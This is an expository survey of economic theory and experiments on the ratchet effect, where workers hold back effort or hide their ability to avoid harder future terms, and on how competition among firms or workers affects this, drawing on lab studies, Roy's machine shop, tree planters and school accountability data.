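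Employers sometimes write contracts that make leaving costly. *Incentives and Careers in Organizations* (Gibbons, 1996) describes research by Alston and Higgs on cotton farming in the American South, where farmers bid against each other for labor at harvest time when prices were high. Wage workers had no reason to turn down a better offer, but workers paid a share of the crop would have lost that share by leaving. This deterrent presumably ended once the harvest was in. The ratchet effect would return only if leaving stayed costly until the next contract was due.

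### Two workers for each firm

Competition among workers can also stop able ones from hiding their ability, but for a different reason. In this version of the game, each firm has one stand to rent out and two workers to choose from. One worker runs the stand in the first stage. The firm then sets a fee for the second stage and decides which worker to ask first. If that worker refuses, the firm makes the same offer to the other.

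Hiding ability is worthwhile only if the worker gets the stand again at a low fee. Suppose each type produces its own best output in the first week, so the firm charges 66 after seeing 100 units and 30 after seeing 50. An able worker who produced 50 would like to rent the stand again for 30. But the other worker would accept that fee too, so the firm has no particular reason to choose the first worker again. If it chooses the other worker, the one who hid his ability ends up with only 22.5.

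If he had produced 100 instead, he would have earned 69 if the firm came back to him first. Even if it tried the other worker first, he would have earned 59 on average, because there are 12 chances in 17 that the other worker is less able and refuses to pay 66. (The odds come from sessions with 18 workers, six of them able. Once one able worker has been set aside, 12 of the other 17 are less able.)

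What happens if all able workers hide? The firm then learns nothing in the first week, but with two workers to approach it can gamble on the high fee. Let p be its estimate of the chance that its current worker is able. If he is less able, the other worker is also less able with probability 11/17. Both of them therefore refuse the high fee with probability (11/17)(1 − p), and asking for 66 brings in, on average,

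66 × [1 − (11/17)(1 − p)].

This is more than 30 if p is above 19/121, or about 16 per cent. The working paper by Charness and colleagues gives a cut-off of 36/121, or about 30 per cent, because its inequality mistakenly multiplies 66 by the chance that neither worker is able instead of the chance that at least one is. The error does not affect the paper's conclusions. In the equilibria the paper examines, the firm's estimate is always either 0, which is below both cut-offs, or 1/3 or 1, which are above both.

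When everyone produces 50, p is 1/3 and the high fee brings in about 37.5, so the firm asks for 66. An able worker who hid his ability pays the high fee anyway and earns at most 22.5 + 34 = 56.5. He would earn at least 59 by producing 100 in the first week, so pooling cannot last.

The separating equilibria depend on what the firm does when it doesn't care which worker it gets. If it always went back to the worker it knew, an able worker could hide his ability and earn 92.5, as he did without competition. Charness and colleagues consider a firm that ignores first-week output and chooses at random whom to ask first. To keep able workers from hiding their ability, it has to ask the other worker first more than 39 per cent of the time. A firm that had to pay to train a new worker would probably not do this, and Charness and colleagues acknowledge that their predictions change if the firm bears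 the cost of switching workers.

The result holds up better if the firm can lower its fee after a refusal. The firm then does best to ask its current worker for 66, whatever he has produced, and to offer the stand to the other worker for 30 if he refuses. A worker can't get a lower fee by hiding his ability, so able workers produce 100. However, less able workers always lose the stand after the first week.

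Both kinds of competition restore efficient output in the first week, but they divide the gains very differently. The table shows how much Charness and colleagues predict each firm and each able worker will earn over the three weeks.

| Market | Each firm | Each able worker |
|---|---|---|
| One firm and one worker | 45 | 92.5 |
| Two firms for each worker | 22.5 | 105 |
| Two workers for each firm | 57 | 59.2 |

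The last figure is an average that includes able workers who did not have the stand in the first week. When workers compete for jobs, the able ones stop holding back but earn about a third less than when they could hide their ability. A rise in output after competition increases is therefore not evidence that workers have benefited.

Some employers create turnover on purpose. *Job Transfers and Incentives in Complex Organizations* (Ickes and Samuelson, 1987) tries to explain why Soviet enterprises and the US military routinely moved people between jobs, although each move wasted skills that were useful only in the old job. In the model, only the worker knows how productive his job is, and he has less reason to hide it by holding back effort if someone else will face the harder target. The paper finds conditions under which the extra effort is worth more than the lost skills.

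Transfers therefore help with the kind of secret that outside offers fail to protect. They would do little for a worker hiding his own ability, because he takes it to the next job and his employer will remember how he did in the last one. Charness and colleagues point out that the employer must also commit to the transfers in advance, whereas in their game the firm changes workers only because it has no reason not to when the time comes.

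### When rivals can see the record

In the version with two firms, only the incumbent sees what the worker produced. Charness and colleagues do not analyze the case where the outsider sees it too, but a new calculation with their payoffs suggests that this would not make the worker safer, even though both firms would then know how good he was. If both firms know that the worker is able, they earn the following amounts in the second stage, with the incumbent's earnings first in each pair.

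| | Outsider asks for 30 | Outsider asks for 66 |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent asks for 30 | 15, 15 | 30, 0 |
| Incumbent asks for 66 | 0, 30 | 33, 33 |

Both firms asking for 30 is still an equilibrium, since a firm that asked for more would lose the worker. But the public record adds a second equilibrium, in which both ask for 66. Each then earns 33 on average, and neither wants to undercut the other because that would bring in only 30. Without the record, the outsider thought there was a one in three chance that the worker was able, so matching a fee of 66 was worth only 11 to it and it could be relied on to undercut.

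If the worker expects both firms to ask for 66, he will hide his ability again. Revealing it by producing 100 in the first week would earn him 69, while producing 50 would earn him 92.5, because neither firm would learn his ability and both would ask for 30. He will also hide it if he puts the risk that both ask for 66 above about 35 per cent. With no such risk, revealing his ability earns him 12.5 more than hiding it, and each percentage point of risk reduces that gain by 0.36.

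In the bad equilibrium both firms ask for 66, but a firm does better by asking for 66 only if it is more than five-sixths sure that its rival will do the same. If it thinks its rival is equally likely to ask for either fee, it expects to earn 22.5 by asking for 30 and 16.5 by asking for 66. Two owners who had never met would therefore probably settle on the low fee, but owners who dealt with each other every term might become confident enough to keep the fee high. Charness and colleagues consider collusion against able workers very unlikely in their version because of what each party knows, but a public record would remove that obstacle to collusion.

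A third firm eliminates the bad equilibrium. If all three ask for 66, each earns 22 on average, and any of them can earn 30 by undercutting. The number of firms needed depends on how far apart the fees are. If the high fee were 96, three firms would earn 32 each on average and could sustain that fee, so eliminating the bad equilibrium would take a fourth firm.

The bad equilibrium also depends on the firms having only two fees to choose from. If they could ask for any amount, one could ask for 65 instead of 66 and get the worker for certain, earning 65 instead of an average of 33. The other would then ask for 64, and so on down. In this simple game, where an empty stand earns nothing and each firm sets its fee only once, competition would drive the fee to zero even if everyone knew the worker was able.

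A public record is therefore harmless here if there are several buyers or if prices can move freely. It can hurt able workers in a thin market (one with few buyers) if prices come in large steps or the buyers have learned not to undercut each other. Even then, it does so only if each firm is at least 10/11 sure that the worker is able. If the record left a fair amount of doubt, the outsider would stay at the low fee.

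### Career concerns

Most employers agree on a wage before they see the work, so they care about a worker's ability and will bid more for someone whose past results are good. The owner of a food stand, by contrast, can be indifferent to the ability of the person who rents it. Models of career concerns describe markets where employers bid based on past results. Typically, nobody in these models knows the worker's ability at the start, including the worker, and all employers learn about it from his results.

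Eugene Fama suggested in 1980 that career concerns might make incentive contracts for managers unnecessary. But according to Gibbons's 1996 survey, Holmström showed that career concerns would make managers work too hard early in their careers and not hard enough later. Early on, employers are still forming their opinion of a manager, and a good reputation can benefit him for many years. Later, employers have largely made up their minds, and he has few years left to benefit.

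In 1992 Gibbons and Kevin Murphy added incentive contracts to Holmström's model. They predicted that a manager's pay should depend more on results as he approaches retirement, to make up for his weakening career concerns. Their evidence on chief executives' pay was consistent with this.

Gérard Roland and Khalid Sekkat published a related model in 2000, about managers in economies that were moving away from central planning. Charness and colleagues place it closer to career concerns than to the ratchet effect, because outside employers can see how the managers perform in the first stage. With career concerns, an able worker gains more than safety, since good results bring him better offers, but only if employers can see those results. In the game that Charness and colleagues study and in the model of Kanemoto and Macleod, he is safe even though outsiders have seen nothing, as long as he has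 an alternative that is worth more to him than to a less able worker.

### When outside offers are rare

In standard models of career concerns, other employers are always ready to bid for a worker. Stratton (2026), in *Motivation Under Monopsony*, examines what happens when they bid only occasionally, for example because job searches take time, few firms need the worker's skills, or he has signed a noncompete agreement.

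In his introductory example, a worker is employed for two periods. The worker's output depends on ability and luck. Everyone can see the output, but the contract cannot tie pay to it. Two quantities determine how the worker's pay responds to output.

- ρ (rho) measures how much a result tells employers about ability. It equals the variance of ability divided by the variance of ability plus the variance of luck. If luck plays no part, ρ is 1, and if results are nearly all luck, it is close to 0. When output is one unit higher than expected, employers raise their forecast of the worker's next output by ρ.
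- q is the probability that the worker meets a second employer before his next wage is settled.

Suppose a worker is expected to produce $100 a day and earns $100 (the figures are invented). Ability and luck vary equally, so ρ is one half, and the chance q that he has a second offer is one in five. If he produces $90, employers expect $95 from him next time. His firm would now rather lose him than keep paying $100, so it can credibly threaten to dismiss him, and his wage falls to $95. If he produces $110, employers expect $105. With a second offer he could get a wage of $105, but four times out of five he has none and his wage stays at $100, so on average it rises by only $1.

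Bad results therefore cut pay at rate ρ, here 50 cents for each dollar of output, while good results raise it at rate qρ, or 10 cents. If outside offers always arrived, q would be 1 and the two rates would be equal, as in the usual models of career concerns.

The worker has a strong reason to reach $100 and little reason to go beyond it. He also has a reason to avoid risk, even if he doesn't mind risk itself. A project that is equally likely to produce $90 or $110 gives him an expected wage of $98, the average of $95 and $101. A safe project that produces $97 gives him $98.50. If his employer doesn't know he had a choice, he will pick the safe project, although it produces $3 less on average.

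Stratton extends the example to a long career and finds that the two distortions affect different workers. Those with secure jobs put in too little effort but take roughly the right amount of risk, while those close to dismissal or a pay cut work hard but take too little risk.

These results depend on the existing wage staying in force unless one side can credibly threaten to leave. If worker and firm bargained from scratch each time, rare outside offers would still weaken the incentive to work, but good and bad results would count equally. If the worker could get part of the gain from good results without an outside offer, the asymmetry would shrink but not disappear. With a half share, the man who produced $110 could expect a $3 raise, compared with a $5 cut for producing $90. If the firm could not cut wages at all, it would dismiss him after a bad result, which would make him even more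 eager to reach the acceptable level.

Stratton cites studies of line employees, security analysts, fund managers and executives in which poor performance was punished more than good performance was rewarded. His model offers one explanation, whereas earlier models assumed that firms could dismiss people but not give them raises.

Stratton's worker, like the tyre builders who stopped at 90 pieces, does enough and no more, but he is not hiding his ability. The model contains no private information about it, because the worker learns how good he is at the same time as his employers do. A very good result may go unrewarded, but the firm cannot cut his wage afterwards, because it plainly wants to keep him. The owner of the food stand, by contrast, can use a good first week against the worker when setting the fee for the second stage.

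Stratton also considers a market in which other employers can always make offers but only sometimes see the worker's performance. Workers in this market behave much as they do when offers are rare, because employers who have not seen a worker's results suspect that anyone willing to move has done badly, and so will not bid competitively.

This differs from Kanemoto and Macleod's model, where outside firms need to know nothing, because the two models assume different contracts. In Kanemoto and Macleod's, outside firms can pay by the piece, so a new worker who turns out to be slow earns less and the firm is protected. In Stratton's, the contract cannot depend on output, so a firm that hires a slow worker at a high wage bears the loss.

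## Laboratory experiments with and without competition

An economist who sees a factory worker stop at 90 pieces can only guess whether he is holding back, because only the worker knows how much he could have produced. In a laboratory, the experimenter sets each player's ability and records every choice. The experimenter can also add a second employer while changing almost nothing else, which is very hard to do in a real labor market. However, the jobs are artificial and the stakes are usually small.

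### Learning to hold back

The first experiment found little sign of the ratchet effect. In *The Ratchet Principle in a Principal Agent Game with Unknown Costs* (Chaudhuri, 1997), a principal set an agent's output quota in each of two periods. The agent's costs were equally likely to be high or low, and only the agent knew which. An agent who revealed low costs in the first period risked a harder quota in the second, but most agents still revealed their costs. The principals often failed to use what they had learned.

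These agents may have been less naive than they seem. Cardella and Depew (2016), in *Testing for the Ratchet Effect*, point out that principals seldom set harder quotas for agents they knew were efficient, so agents had little reason to hide their efficiency. Charness and colleagues suggest instead that the game was rather complex and gave players too little context to learn from. Complexity can have this effect. In later field and laboratory experiments, Abeler, Huffman and Raymond (2023), in *Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality and Effort Provision*, found that complicated pay schemes obscured some of the incentives, and workers put in more effort than fully rational workers would have.

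Cooper, Kagel and colleagues (1999), in *Gaming Against Managers in Incentive Systems*, simplified the game and raised the stakes. They recruited Chinese students and Chinese managers who had dealt with planners, and paid them large sums relative to their incomes. The players made only the two decisions that matter for the ratchet effect. The firm chose its output in the first period, and the planner chose how to pay the firm in the second.

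Efficient firms learned to hold back, but slowly, and some never did. When the experimenters raised the stakes fivefold, more players behaved strategically from the start. Some sessions used the words "planner" and "manager" and others used neutral language. The realistic wording made participants who were managers by profession more strategic but had little effect on students. A familiar setting therefore seems to help mainly people who have experience of it, so lack of context explains Chaudhuri's result less well than it first appears to.

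Charness and colleagues set their experiment at a campus food stand, which students could easily picture. They recruited 159 engineering and business students in France for nine sessions, three for each kind of market. Each session began with five rounds of a one-week rental. The players then received instructions for the two-stage game and played it 20 times, with new random partners in each round. Students played the firms and the able workers, and a computer played the less able workers. Everyone knew that the computer always produced 50 units, accepted the low fee and refused the high one.

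In the sessions with one firm for each worker, able workers produced 100 units in 93 per cent of the one-stage rounds. When a second stage followed, they did so in 38 per cent of first stages (106 of 280). They produced 50 in 61 per cent, and turned down the stand in the other three cases. Of the 14 able workers, nine rarely produced 100 in these first stages except in the early rounds, four always did, and one seemed to choose almost at random.

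Firms that had seen 100 units asked for the high fee 92.5 per cent of the time, compared with 11.9 per cent for firms that had seen 50. At those rates, an able worker could expect about 88 units from a round by hiding his ability and 72 by revealing it. The difference was worth only about 16 euro cents, so it is perhaps surprising that so many students hid their ability.

### The same game in Japan

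Morita and Mori repeated the game without competition at Kansai University in *A discount factor and the ratchet effect* (2020). Their able workers produced 100 units in 63 per cent of first stages, so they hid their ability much less often than the French students. Hiding would still have been more profitable, because firms asked for the high fee after 81 per cent of high outputs and only 9 per cent of low ones.

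Morita and Mori suggest that the French students, who studied engineering or business, may have been better at mathematics or strategic thinking than their own students, who came from many fields. They also suggest that Japanese players may have cared more about their partners' earnings. Within the Japanese sample, players who rated themselves better at mathematics hid their ability more often. But Charness and colleagues found no reliable link between hiding and school marks in mathematics, and neither study had more than a few dozen able workers. The amount of hiding varies a lot between groups of students, for reasons that are still unclear.

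Morita and Mori also ran versions in which the second stage might not take place. If it took place one time in five, able workers would lose more by hiding than they could expect to gain. If it took place half the time, hiding should still have been worthwhile, since an able worker would give up 12.5 in the first week for an even chance of saving 36 later. But able workers produced 100 units in 95 per cent of rounds in the first version and 96 per cent in the second.

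The 96 per cent appears to contradict the theory, and Morita and Mori suggest that some workers may have disliked the risk. The firms' behavior provides a simpler explanation. In this version, firms asked for the high fee after 72 per cent of high outputs and 20 per cent of low ones, so if the second stage took place, hiding saved an able worker about 19 units on average, not 36. With an even chance of a second stage, that was worth about 9 units, less than the 12.5 it cost. Workers who revealed their ability therefore earned more on average. But they could only have learned this from experience, and most of them produced 100 from the start.

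### Stuffing envelopes

In all these games, players choose a number and the computer deducts the cost of producing it. Cardella and Depew instead had students at Texas Tech University do real work, stuffing and sealing fundraising letters for the university's alumni association in two ten-minute periods, at 20 cents a letter. The association mailed the letters.

Cardella and Depew first paid 42 students the same rate in both periods to find out how fast people could work. The students completed an average of 34.6 letters in the first period, with a range of 17 to 54. The average rose to 44.7 in the second period, presumably because the students had found quicker ways to do the job.

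Another 45 students learned before they started that anyone who completed more than 29 letters in the first period would earn only 10 cents a letter in the second. Of these, 71 per cent completed 29 or fewer, compared with 24 per cent of those whose rate would not be cut. Over a third stopped at 28 or 29. A student who worked at the average speed in both periods would have earned $14.74 by stopping at 29 in the first period and $11.39 by continuing, so the reward for holding back was much larger than in the food-stand game.

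Cardella and Depew also found that students who held back were less productive later, probably because they had practiced less. The food-stand game leaves out this effect, since an able worker can produce 100 units in the second stage no matter how little he produced in the first.

Many piecework employers set one rate for everybody, so Cardella and Depew also tested a rule for groups of seven. The rate fell for the whole group if four or more members completed over 29 letters. Each student could therefore earn as much as possible and hope that others would hold back. Only 29 per cent of students stopped at 29 letters or fewer, hardly more than when the rate was not at risk of being cut.

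But when the seven students could talk for three minutes before they started, the figure rose to 53 per cent. Talking helped even though they could not enforce an agreement, because they worked behind screens and could not see who kept to it. If an employer sets one rate for a whole group, workers may need to cooperate to protect it, which may be why the tyre builders warned newcomers not to make too many pieces.

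No employer made decisions in this experiment. The students knew the exact threshold and penalty in advance, as they would under one of Weitzman's mechanical rules. The results are therefore good evidence of how workers respond to a ratchet, but no evidence of whether employers would apply one. The students also had no other job to switch to.

### Adding rivals

Charness and colleagues tested competition in the other six sessions of their experiment. In three, each worker could choose between two firms, and in the other three, each firm could choose between two workers. The table compares these markets with the one without competition. Earnings are averages per two-stage round, in units.

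| | One firm, one worker | Two firms per worker | Two workers per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able workers who produced 100 in one-stage rounds | 92.9% | 95.6% | 100% |
| Able workers who produced 100 in the first of two stages | 37.9% | 100% | 88.4% |
| Firms that asked for the high fee after seeing 100 | 92.5% | 30.0% | 93.8% |
| Firms that asked for the high fee after seeing 50 | 11.9% | 4.7% | 46.1% |
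| Able worker's earnings | 80.2 | 103.8 | 43.7 |
| Firm's earnings | 47.1 | 22.6 | 51.2 |

When two firms competed for each worker, able workers never hid their ability. They produced 100 units in all 180 first stages, as Kanemoto and Macleod's reasoning implies. The incumbent firm still asked for the high fee 30 per cent of the time, although it should have expected to lose the worker. But the outside firm asked for the low fee 90 per cent of the time, so able workers had at least one low-fee offer in 174 of 180 cases.

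Incumbents that tried to exploit what they had learned did badly. Of the 54 that asked an able worker for a fee of 66, only three kept him, so they earned less than 4 units on average in the second stage. Those that asked for 30 earned about 17. Firms in this market asked for the high fee less often as the rounds went by, which suggests that some were learning this from experience.

The figure of 100 per cent is hard to interpret because producing 100 is the best strategy with two firms, but it is also what a worker would do if he never thought about the second stage. Some of these nine able workers may not have understood that the second firm protected them. Failing to think ahead is unlikely to explain all nine, however, since only four of the 14 able workers in the market without competition always produced 100.

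With two workers for each firm, able workers hid their ability in only 19 of 164 cases, and one person accounted for 11 of those. The firms did not behave as predicted. After seeing 50 units, a firm should have concluded that its worker was less able and charged the low fee, but firms asked for the high fee almost half the time. According to Charness and colleagues, a firm should also have offered the stand to the other worker first, but firms did so in only 37 per cent of these cases.

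An able worker could still expect to do better by revealing his ability than by hiding it. He could expect about 69 units over the two stages if he produced 100, compared with about 62 if he produced 50 and firms treated him like anyone else with that output. Revealing ability was better partly because the high fee was so common even after low output.

In a 2008 draft, Charness and colleagues gave a different explanation, that able workers showed their ability because they wanted to keep the stand, much like people with career concerns. The later version puts more weight on turnover, since a worker who may lose the stand anyway gains less by hiding his ability. The data fit both explanations. When a worker had produced 100 units, firms asked the same worker first 91 per cent of the time, so high output did improve his chance of getting another offer, though usually at the high fee.

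### Who gained from competition

Each time an able worker hid his ability, 12.5 units of surplus were lost. Without competition, the loss averaged about 7.6 units per able worker per round. It disappeared when firms competed for workers and fell to about 1.4 units when workers competed for stands.

Able workers earned 29 per cent more when two firms competed than when there was only one. Each competing firm earned half as much as a single firm did, mainly because there were twice as many firms. Together, the two firms took in 45.2 units per worker, almost as much as the single firm's 47.1.

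When workers competed for stands, able workers earned little more than half as much as they had without competition. Part of the drop occurred because only half the workers could have a stand in the first week, which is unrelated to the ratchet effect. The firms also charged high fees more often than predicted, so able workers waiting for a stand got fewer low-fee offers. Able workers earned 43.7 units on average, compared with the 59.2 that Charness and colleagues had predicted.

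High fees also left some stands empty. If a firm asked for 66 and both of its workers were less able, its stand stayed empty for two weeks and a surplus of 50 was lost. The firms' choices and the mix of workers imply that this happened to about one stand in five, compared with about one in 12 without competition. Competition among workers therefore nearly ended hiding in the first week but did not make the whole market efficient.

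### Limits of the design

Each market had only three sessions, and players within a session affect each other's choices, but the differences between markets were large. Able workers hid in 52, 59 and 74 per cent of first stages in the three sessions without competition, in 4, 8 and 27 per cent with two workers per firm, and in none with two firms per worker. In a comparison with either of the other markets, the three sessions without competition would rank highest one time in 20 even if competition made no difference. Morita and Mori repeated only the game without competition, so their study does not help establish how reliable the effect of competition is.

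The firms had little freedom over prices. The first-week fee was fixed, so they could not lower it to attract workers, pay able workers to reveal their ability, or raise it to test a worker. Afterwards, they could choose between only two fees. Charness and colleagues expect that freer prices would strengthen their results, because fees would move in favor of whichever side was scarce. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

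The conditions were also favorable to competition. Workers could change firms and firms could change workers at no cost. Partners changed every round, so two firms could not develop an understanding to keep fees high. The outsider never saw the worker's output, so the experiment does not show what happens when rivals share a public record of it.

### Competition over a single contract

Hidden ability causes problems even when the parties deal with each other only once. Suppose a firm offers a demanding job with good pay and an easy job with low pay. If the easy job is too attractive, able workers will take it. To discourage them, the firm reduces the work the easy job requires and cuts the pay to match, so the less able workers who take it produce less than would be efficient.

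In *Hidden Information, Bargaining Power, And Efficiency*, Cabrales, Charness and Villeval (2011) tested whether competition reduces this distortion. In each of 40 rounds, a principal chose one of six menus, each with a demanding contract and an easy one, and the agent picked a contract or refused both. Half of the agents had high ability. In one market, each principal faced a single agent. In another, three agents competed for one principal, and in a third, two principals competed for one agent.

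Competition among agents made the able ones more willing to reveal their ability. On the two least generous menus, an able agent earned more from the easy contract than from the demanding one, but the principal preferred to hire agents who chose the demanding contract. With three agents competing, 64 per cent of the able agents who accepted these menus chose the demanding contract. The share rose from 58 per cent in the first half of the session to 73 per cent in the second, as able agents learned that they had to give up some pay to be hired.

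Principals gained the most from competition between agents. When agents competed, principals earned an average of over 500 points a round from the least generous menus. With only one agent, they earned 270 points or less from the same menus, because agents often refused them.

Matched pairs earned a combined average of 699 points when agents competed, 590 when principals competed and 538 without competition. The first figure is high in large part because principals with three agents to choose from hired an able one 81 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent when they had no choice. If they had hired able and less able agents equally often, the average would have been 615, only slightly more than the 601 points that pairs earned without competition when the agent accepted the offer.

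Competition among principals seems to have helped only by preventing refusals. Agents turned down both offers twice in 720 rounds, but the accepted contracts were worth 591 points on average, slightly less than without competition. Cabrales and colleagues conclude that competition among agents is the most efficient of the three arrangements, though it produces more inequality and leaves two out of three agents without work.

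A mistake in the design makes the result for competing principals hard to trust. These principals increasingly chose the most generous menu, as expected, and it made up 61 per cent of their offers in the second half of the session. Cabrales and colleagues acknowledge that this menu and one other had the wrong parameters. Neither contract on the most generous menu led an able agent to do the efficient amount of work, so a match with such an agent produced 635 points instead of 760.

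Able agents accepted this menu 245 times. If each of those matches had produced 760 points and nobody had behaved differently, the average with competing principals would have been about 633. The maximum for an equal mix of able and less able agents is 635, so the inefficiency that Cabrales and colleagues found when principals competed may come almost entirely from the faulty menu.

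## Evidence from workplaces and real contracts

The students in these experiments played for small sums with strangers. The sociologist Donald Roy studied men who faced a similar choice every working day. He joined a machine shop that paid by the piece, and in 1952 he published what he saw there.

The shop's timing department gave each job a point value based on how difficult it thought the job was. An operator earned one cent a point but never less than 85 cents an hour, so 125 points in an hour brought him $1.25 and 60 points brought him 85 cents. *Quota Restriction and Goldbricking in a Machine Shop* (2012), a blog post, quotes a summary of Roy's figures by the management writer Roger Martin. Operators spent 47 per cent of their hours producing between 115 and 134 points, and 24 per cent producing between 35 and 54. No other range took up more than a small share of their time.

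The higher range came from what the men called "gravy" jobs, which were easy for the points they carried. An operator could have gone well beyond 134 points, but above that level the timing department would lower the job's value, often sharply. When Roy once reached 150, his coworkers were furious. They stayed below the limit by working slowly or loafing for hours.

The lower range came from "stinkers", jobs so hard that an operator had little hope of earning more than the guaranteed 85 cents. Extra work between 35 and 85 points earned him nothing, but below about 35 he risked dismissal for incompetence, so he did just enough to keep his job. Men would have slacked off on these jobs even if the timing department had never changed a rate, so this slacking is not evidence of the ratchet effect.

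Roy estimated that the shop produced about half of what it could have. His estimate covers both kinds of restriction, so the ratchet effect accounts for only part of the loss. The operators were hiding how easy a job was rather than how good they were at it. A new rate applied to everyone who did the job, so the others cared how much Roy produced. An offer from another plant would not have helped them keep the benefit of knowing a job was easy, for the reason Gibbons gave.

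### Firms that kept their rates

Other firms have paid by the piece without losing their workers' cooperation. The best-known is Lincoln Electric, a maker of arc-welding equipment in Cleveland, Ohio. It paid about twice the average industrial wage and still undercut its competitors, according to FEE, an American think tank that promotes free markets.

Carmichael and Macleod regard Lincoln Electric and the cotton-spinning mills of nineteenth-century England as support for their theory about new techniques. A better method would raise a pieceworker's pay if the rate stayed the same, but firms tend to cut the rate when workers start to earn too much, so workers keep good ideas to themselves. In their view, competition makes this unavoidable except at some firms that are sheltered from it.

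Competition could force a firm to break a promise not to cut its piece rate. In an invented example, two mills pay 10 cents a pound, and a spinner makes 50 pounds a day and earns $5. A spinner at the first mill discovers how to make 60 pounds. If the mill keeps its rate, he earns $6, and each pound still costs 10 cents in wages. Once the second mill learns the method, it can hire spinners at 8.5 cents a pound. They earn $5.10, slightly more than before, and the second mill can undersell the first. The first mill then has to cut its rate or lose customers, even if its promise was sincere.

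*When Piece Rates Work* describes how Lancashire mills avoided this problem by negotiating lists of standard piece rates with spinners, which the local community helped to enforce. The lists gave workers a share of the gains from new technology and let firms benefit from regional specialization, so both sides had reasons to limit competition. If every mill in a district pays the same rates, none can undersell its neighbors by cutting pay.

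We cannot tell from two successful cases how many sheltered firms cut their rates anyway. Lincoln Electric's workers may also have cooperated because their jobs paid unusually well and they did not want to lose them. The company failed to reproduce its original plant's success at other sites, which suggests that something besides its pay system mattered.

### Tree planters and a rate that could only rise

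The blog post on Roy's study suggests another remedy, a promise that rates may rise but never fall. A field experiment reported in *Measuring Ratchet Effects within a Firm* (Bellemare and Shearer, 2014) reveals a weakness in this idea. The experiment, run with a tree-planting company in June 2010, tested how its workers would respond if the rate might rise.

The company pays more per tree on steep or rocky ground, which slows planters down. A manager normally inspects each block of land and sets a rate that holds until the crew finishes. For the experiment, he picked two pairs of blocks that he judged equally difficult. Crews first planted one block of each pair at a fixed 16 cents a tree. For the other block, he told them he hadn't had time to inspect the ground but thought it was similar, so they would start at 16 cents. He said that if average output over the first two or three days was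 lower than on the earlier block, he would raise the rate by an unspecified amount and backdate the increase. The planters did not know they were in an experiment.

The table shows how many trees an average planter planted per day.

| | Short block (15 planters) | Long block (8 planters) |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier block, rate fixed at 16 cents | 1,667 | 1,821 |
| Trial days, when the rate might rise | 1,565 | 1,245 |
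| After the rate rose to 20 cents | 1,910 | 1,649 |

After adjusting for the weather and for differences between planters, Bellemare and Shearer estimate that output fell by 359 trees a day, or 19 per cent, when the company had not committed to a rate. Output fell by 265 trees a day on the short block, about 15 per cent, and by 571 on the long one. They describe the fall on the long block as 30 per cent in one passage and 39.6 per cent in another. It is about 31 per cent of the average on the matching block.

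Holding back paid well. At a fixed 16 cents, a planter who planted 1,821 trees a day would have earned about $2,914 in ten days. One who planted 1,245 a day for three trial days and 1,649 a day for the next seven would have earned about $3,056 at 20 cents, with almost 3,000 fewer trees to plant. (The planters could not work this out in advance, because they did not know how large the increase would be.)

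The manager told the crew on the long block to expect ten days' work and the crew on the short block five, so the first crew had longer to benefit from a higher rate. Bellemare and Shearer therefore took the difference between the blocks as support for rotating workers, the remedy that Ickes and Samuelson proposed. But the long block also had a smaller crew, with eight planters rather than 15. The manager looked at average output, so each planter in the smaller crew had more influence on the result, and a smaller group can agree on a plan more easily. On the short block, output fell significantly only on the second day, after the planters had a chance to talk. Because there was only one block of each kind, the experiment cannot separate the effect of job length from that of crew size.

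It is also odd that planters on the long block did not return to their earlier output once they had the higher rate. Bellemare and Shearer suggest that they may not have wanted to show the manager that they had misled him. Or the ground may have been harder than he thought, in which case some of the drop during the trial was not strategic. Even so, this is the most direct field evidence of the ratchet effect described here, because the experimenters changed the company's commitment and little else. A promise never to cut the rate would not have solved the problem, since the planters held back in order to get an increase.

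### Targets based on past results

The planters' manager said he would look at their output and then decide what to pay. Other employers use a formula, as in Weitzman's model, so everyone knows in advance how good results will affect the next target. North Carolina adopted such a formula for its schools in 1996–97. The principal and all the teachers at a school received a bonus if pupils' test scores beat a target based on the pupils' own earlier scores. A good year with a class therefore raised the target for the same children the following year.

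High scores made a school's later targets harder only while the pupils stayed there, and Macartney (2015) used this in *The Dynamic Effects of Educational Accountability* to look for a ratchet effect. Some schools end with fifth grade, when children are about 11, and others continue to eighth grade. When a school ends with fifth grade, the pupils' next school has to meet the harder targets. A school that continues to eighth grade has to meet them itself for three more years, so its fifth-grade teachers have more reason to hold back.

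In Macartney's model, teaching that raises this year's score by one point also raises next year's score by γ points, because children keep part of what they learned. It raises next year's target by α points. If α is larger than γ, the extra teaching leaves the school further from next year's bonus.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and α is 1.1 (both invented). An extra point in fifth grade leaves the school 0.2 points worse off against its target in sixth grade, 0.18 in seventh and 0.16 in eighth. Ignoring discounting, these losses cancel more than half of the original gain, while a school that ends with fifth grade keeps the full gain. The state could remove the distortion by setting α equal to γ, but Macartney warns that an easier target might weaken the incentive to do well in the current year.

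The two kinds of school differ in many other ways, so comparing their test scores would not be enough to show an effect. Before the reform, for instance, 94 per cent of the longer schools were in small towns or rural areas, compared with 46 per cent of the shorter ones. Macartney used records from 1994 to 2005 and compared changes in three steps.

1. He measured how much fifth-grade scores rose after the reform. After adjustment for differences between pupils, teachers and places, they rose by 8.8 points at the shorter schools and 7.3 at the longer ones.
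2. The difference is 1.5 points, but the shorter schools might have been improving faster for some other reason.
3. He therefore subtracted the same difference for fourth grade, where scores rose by 7.5 and 7.1 points. This leaves 1.1 points.

Macartney estimates this remaining gap at 4.7 to 5.9 per cent of a standard deviation in test scores. For comparison, he cites research that attributes 8 to 15 per cent of a standard deviation to teachers. His method probably understates the ratchet effect, because his model implies that fourth-grade teachers at the longer schools would also hold back, and the third step subtracts this effect.

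Principals could also have produced this gap by moving their best teachers to the grades where a high score would do the least harm later. Macartney finds that they did some of this, but that differences in effort account for more than half of the gap. The estimate would be wrong if another change after 1996 had affected fifth grade more than fourth, and had done so differently at the two kinds of school. He checked for several such changes, including families moving and schools adding or dropping grades, and rejected them as explanations.

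Sales quotas can create the same problem when a company bases next year's quota on this year's sales. In *A Structural Model of Sales-Force Compensation Dynamics*, Misra and Nair studied 87 salespeople at a US maker of contact lenses over three years. They built a model of how a salesperson who looks ahead responds to quotas, bonuses, commissions and rising targets, and used it to design a better pay plan. The company adopted the plan, and revenue rose by about 9 per cent, or $12 million a year.

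That figure measures the effect of the whole plan, so it doesn't isolate the cost of the ratchet. Quotas can distort effort even if they never change. For example, a salesperson who has already met this quarter's quota may ask a customer to wait until next quarter to order. The study does show that a model of forward-looking employees can be useful to an employer, which would be surprising if salespeople thought only about today's commission.

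### What field data reveal about competition

These studies show that people hold back when good results would worsen their later terms. None of them varied how easily workers could find another employer, so they cannot show whether competition would have prevented this. The evidence on that question is less direct.

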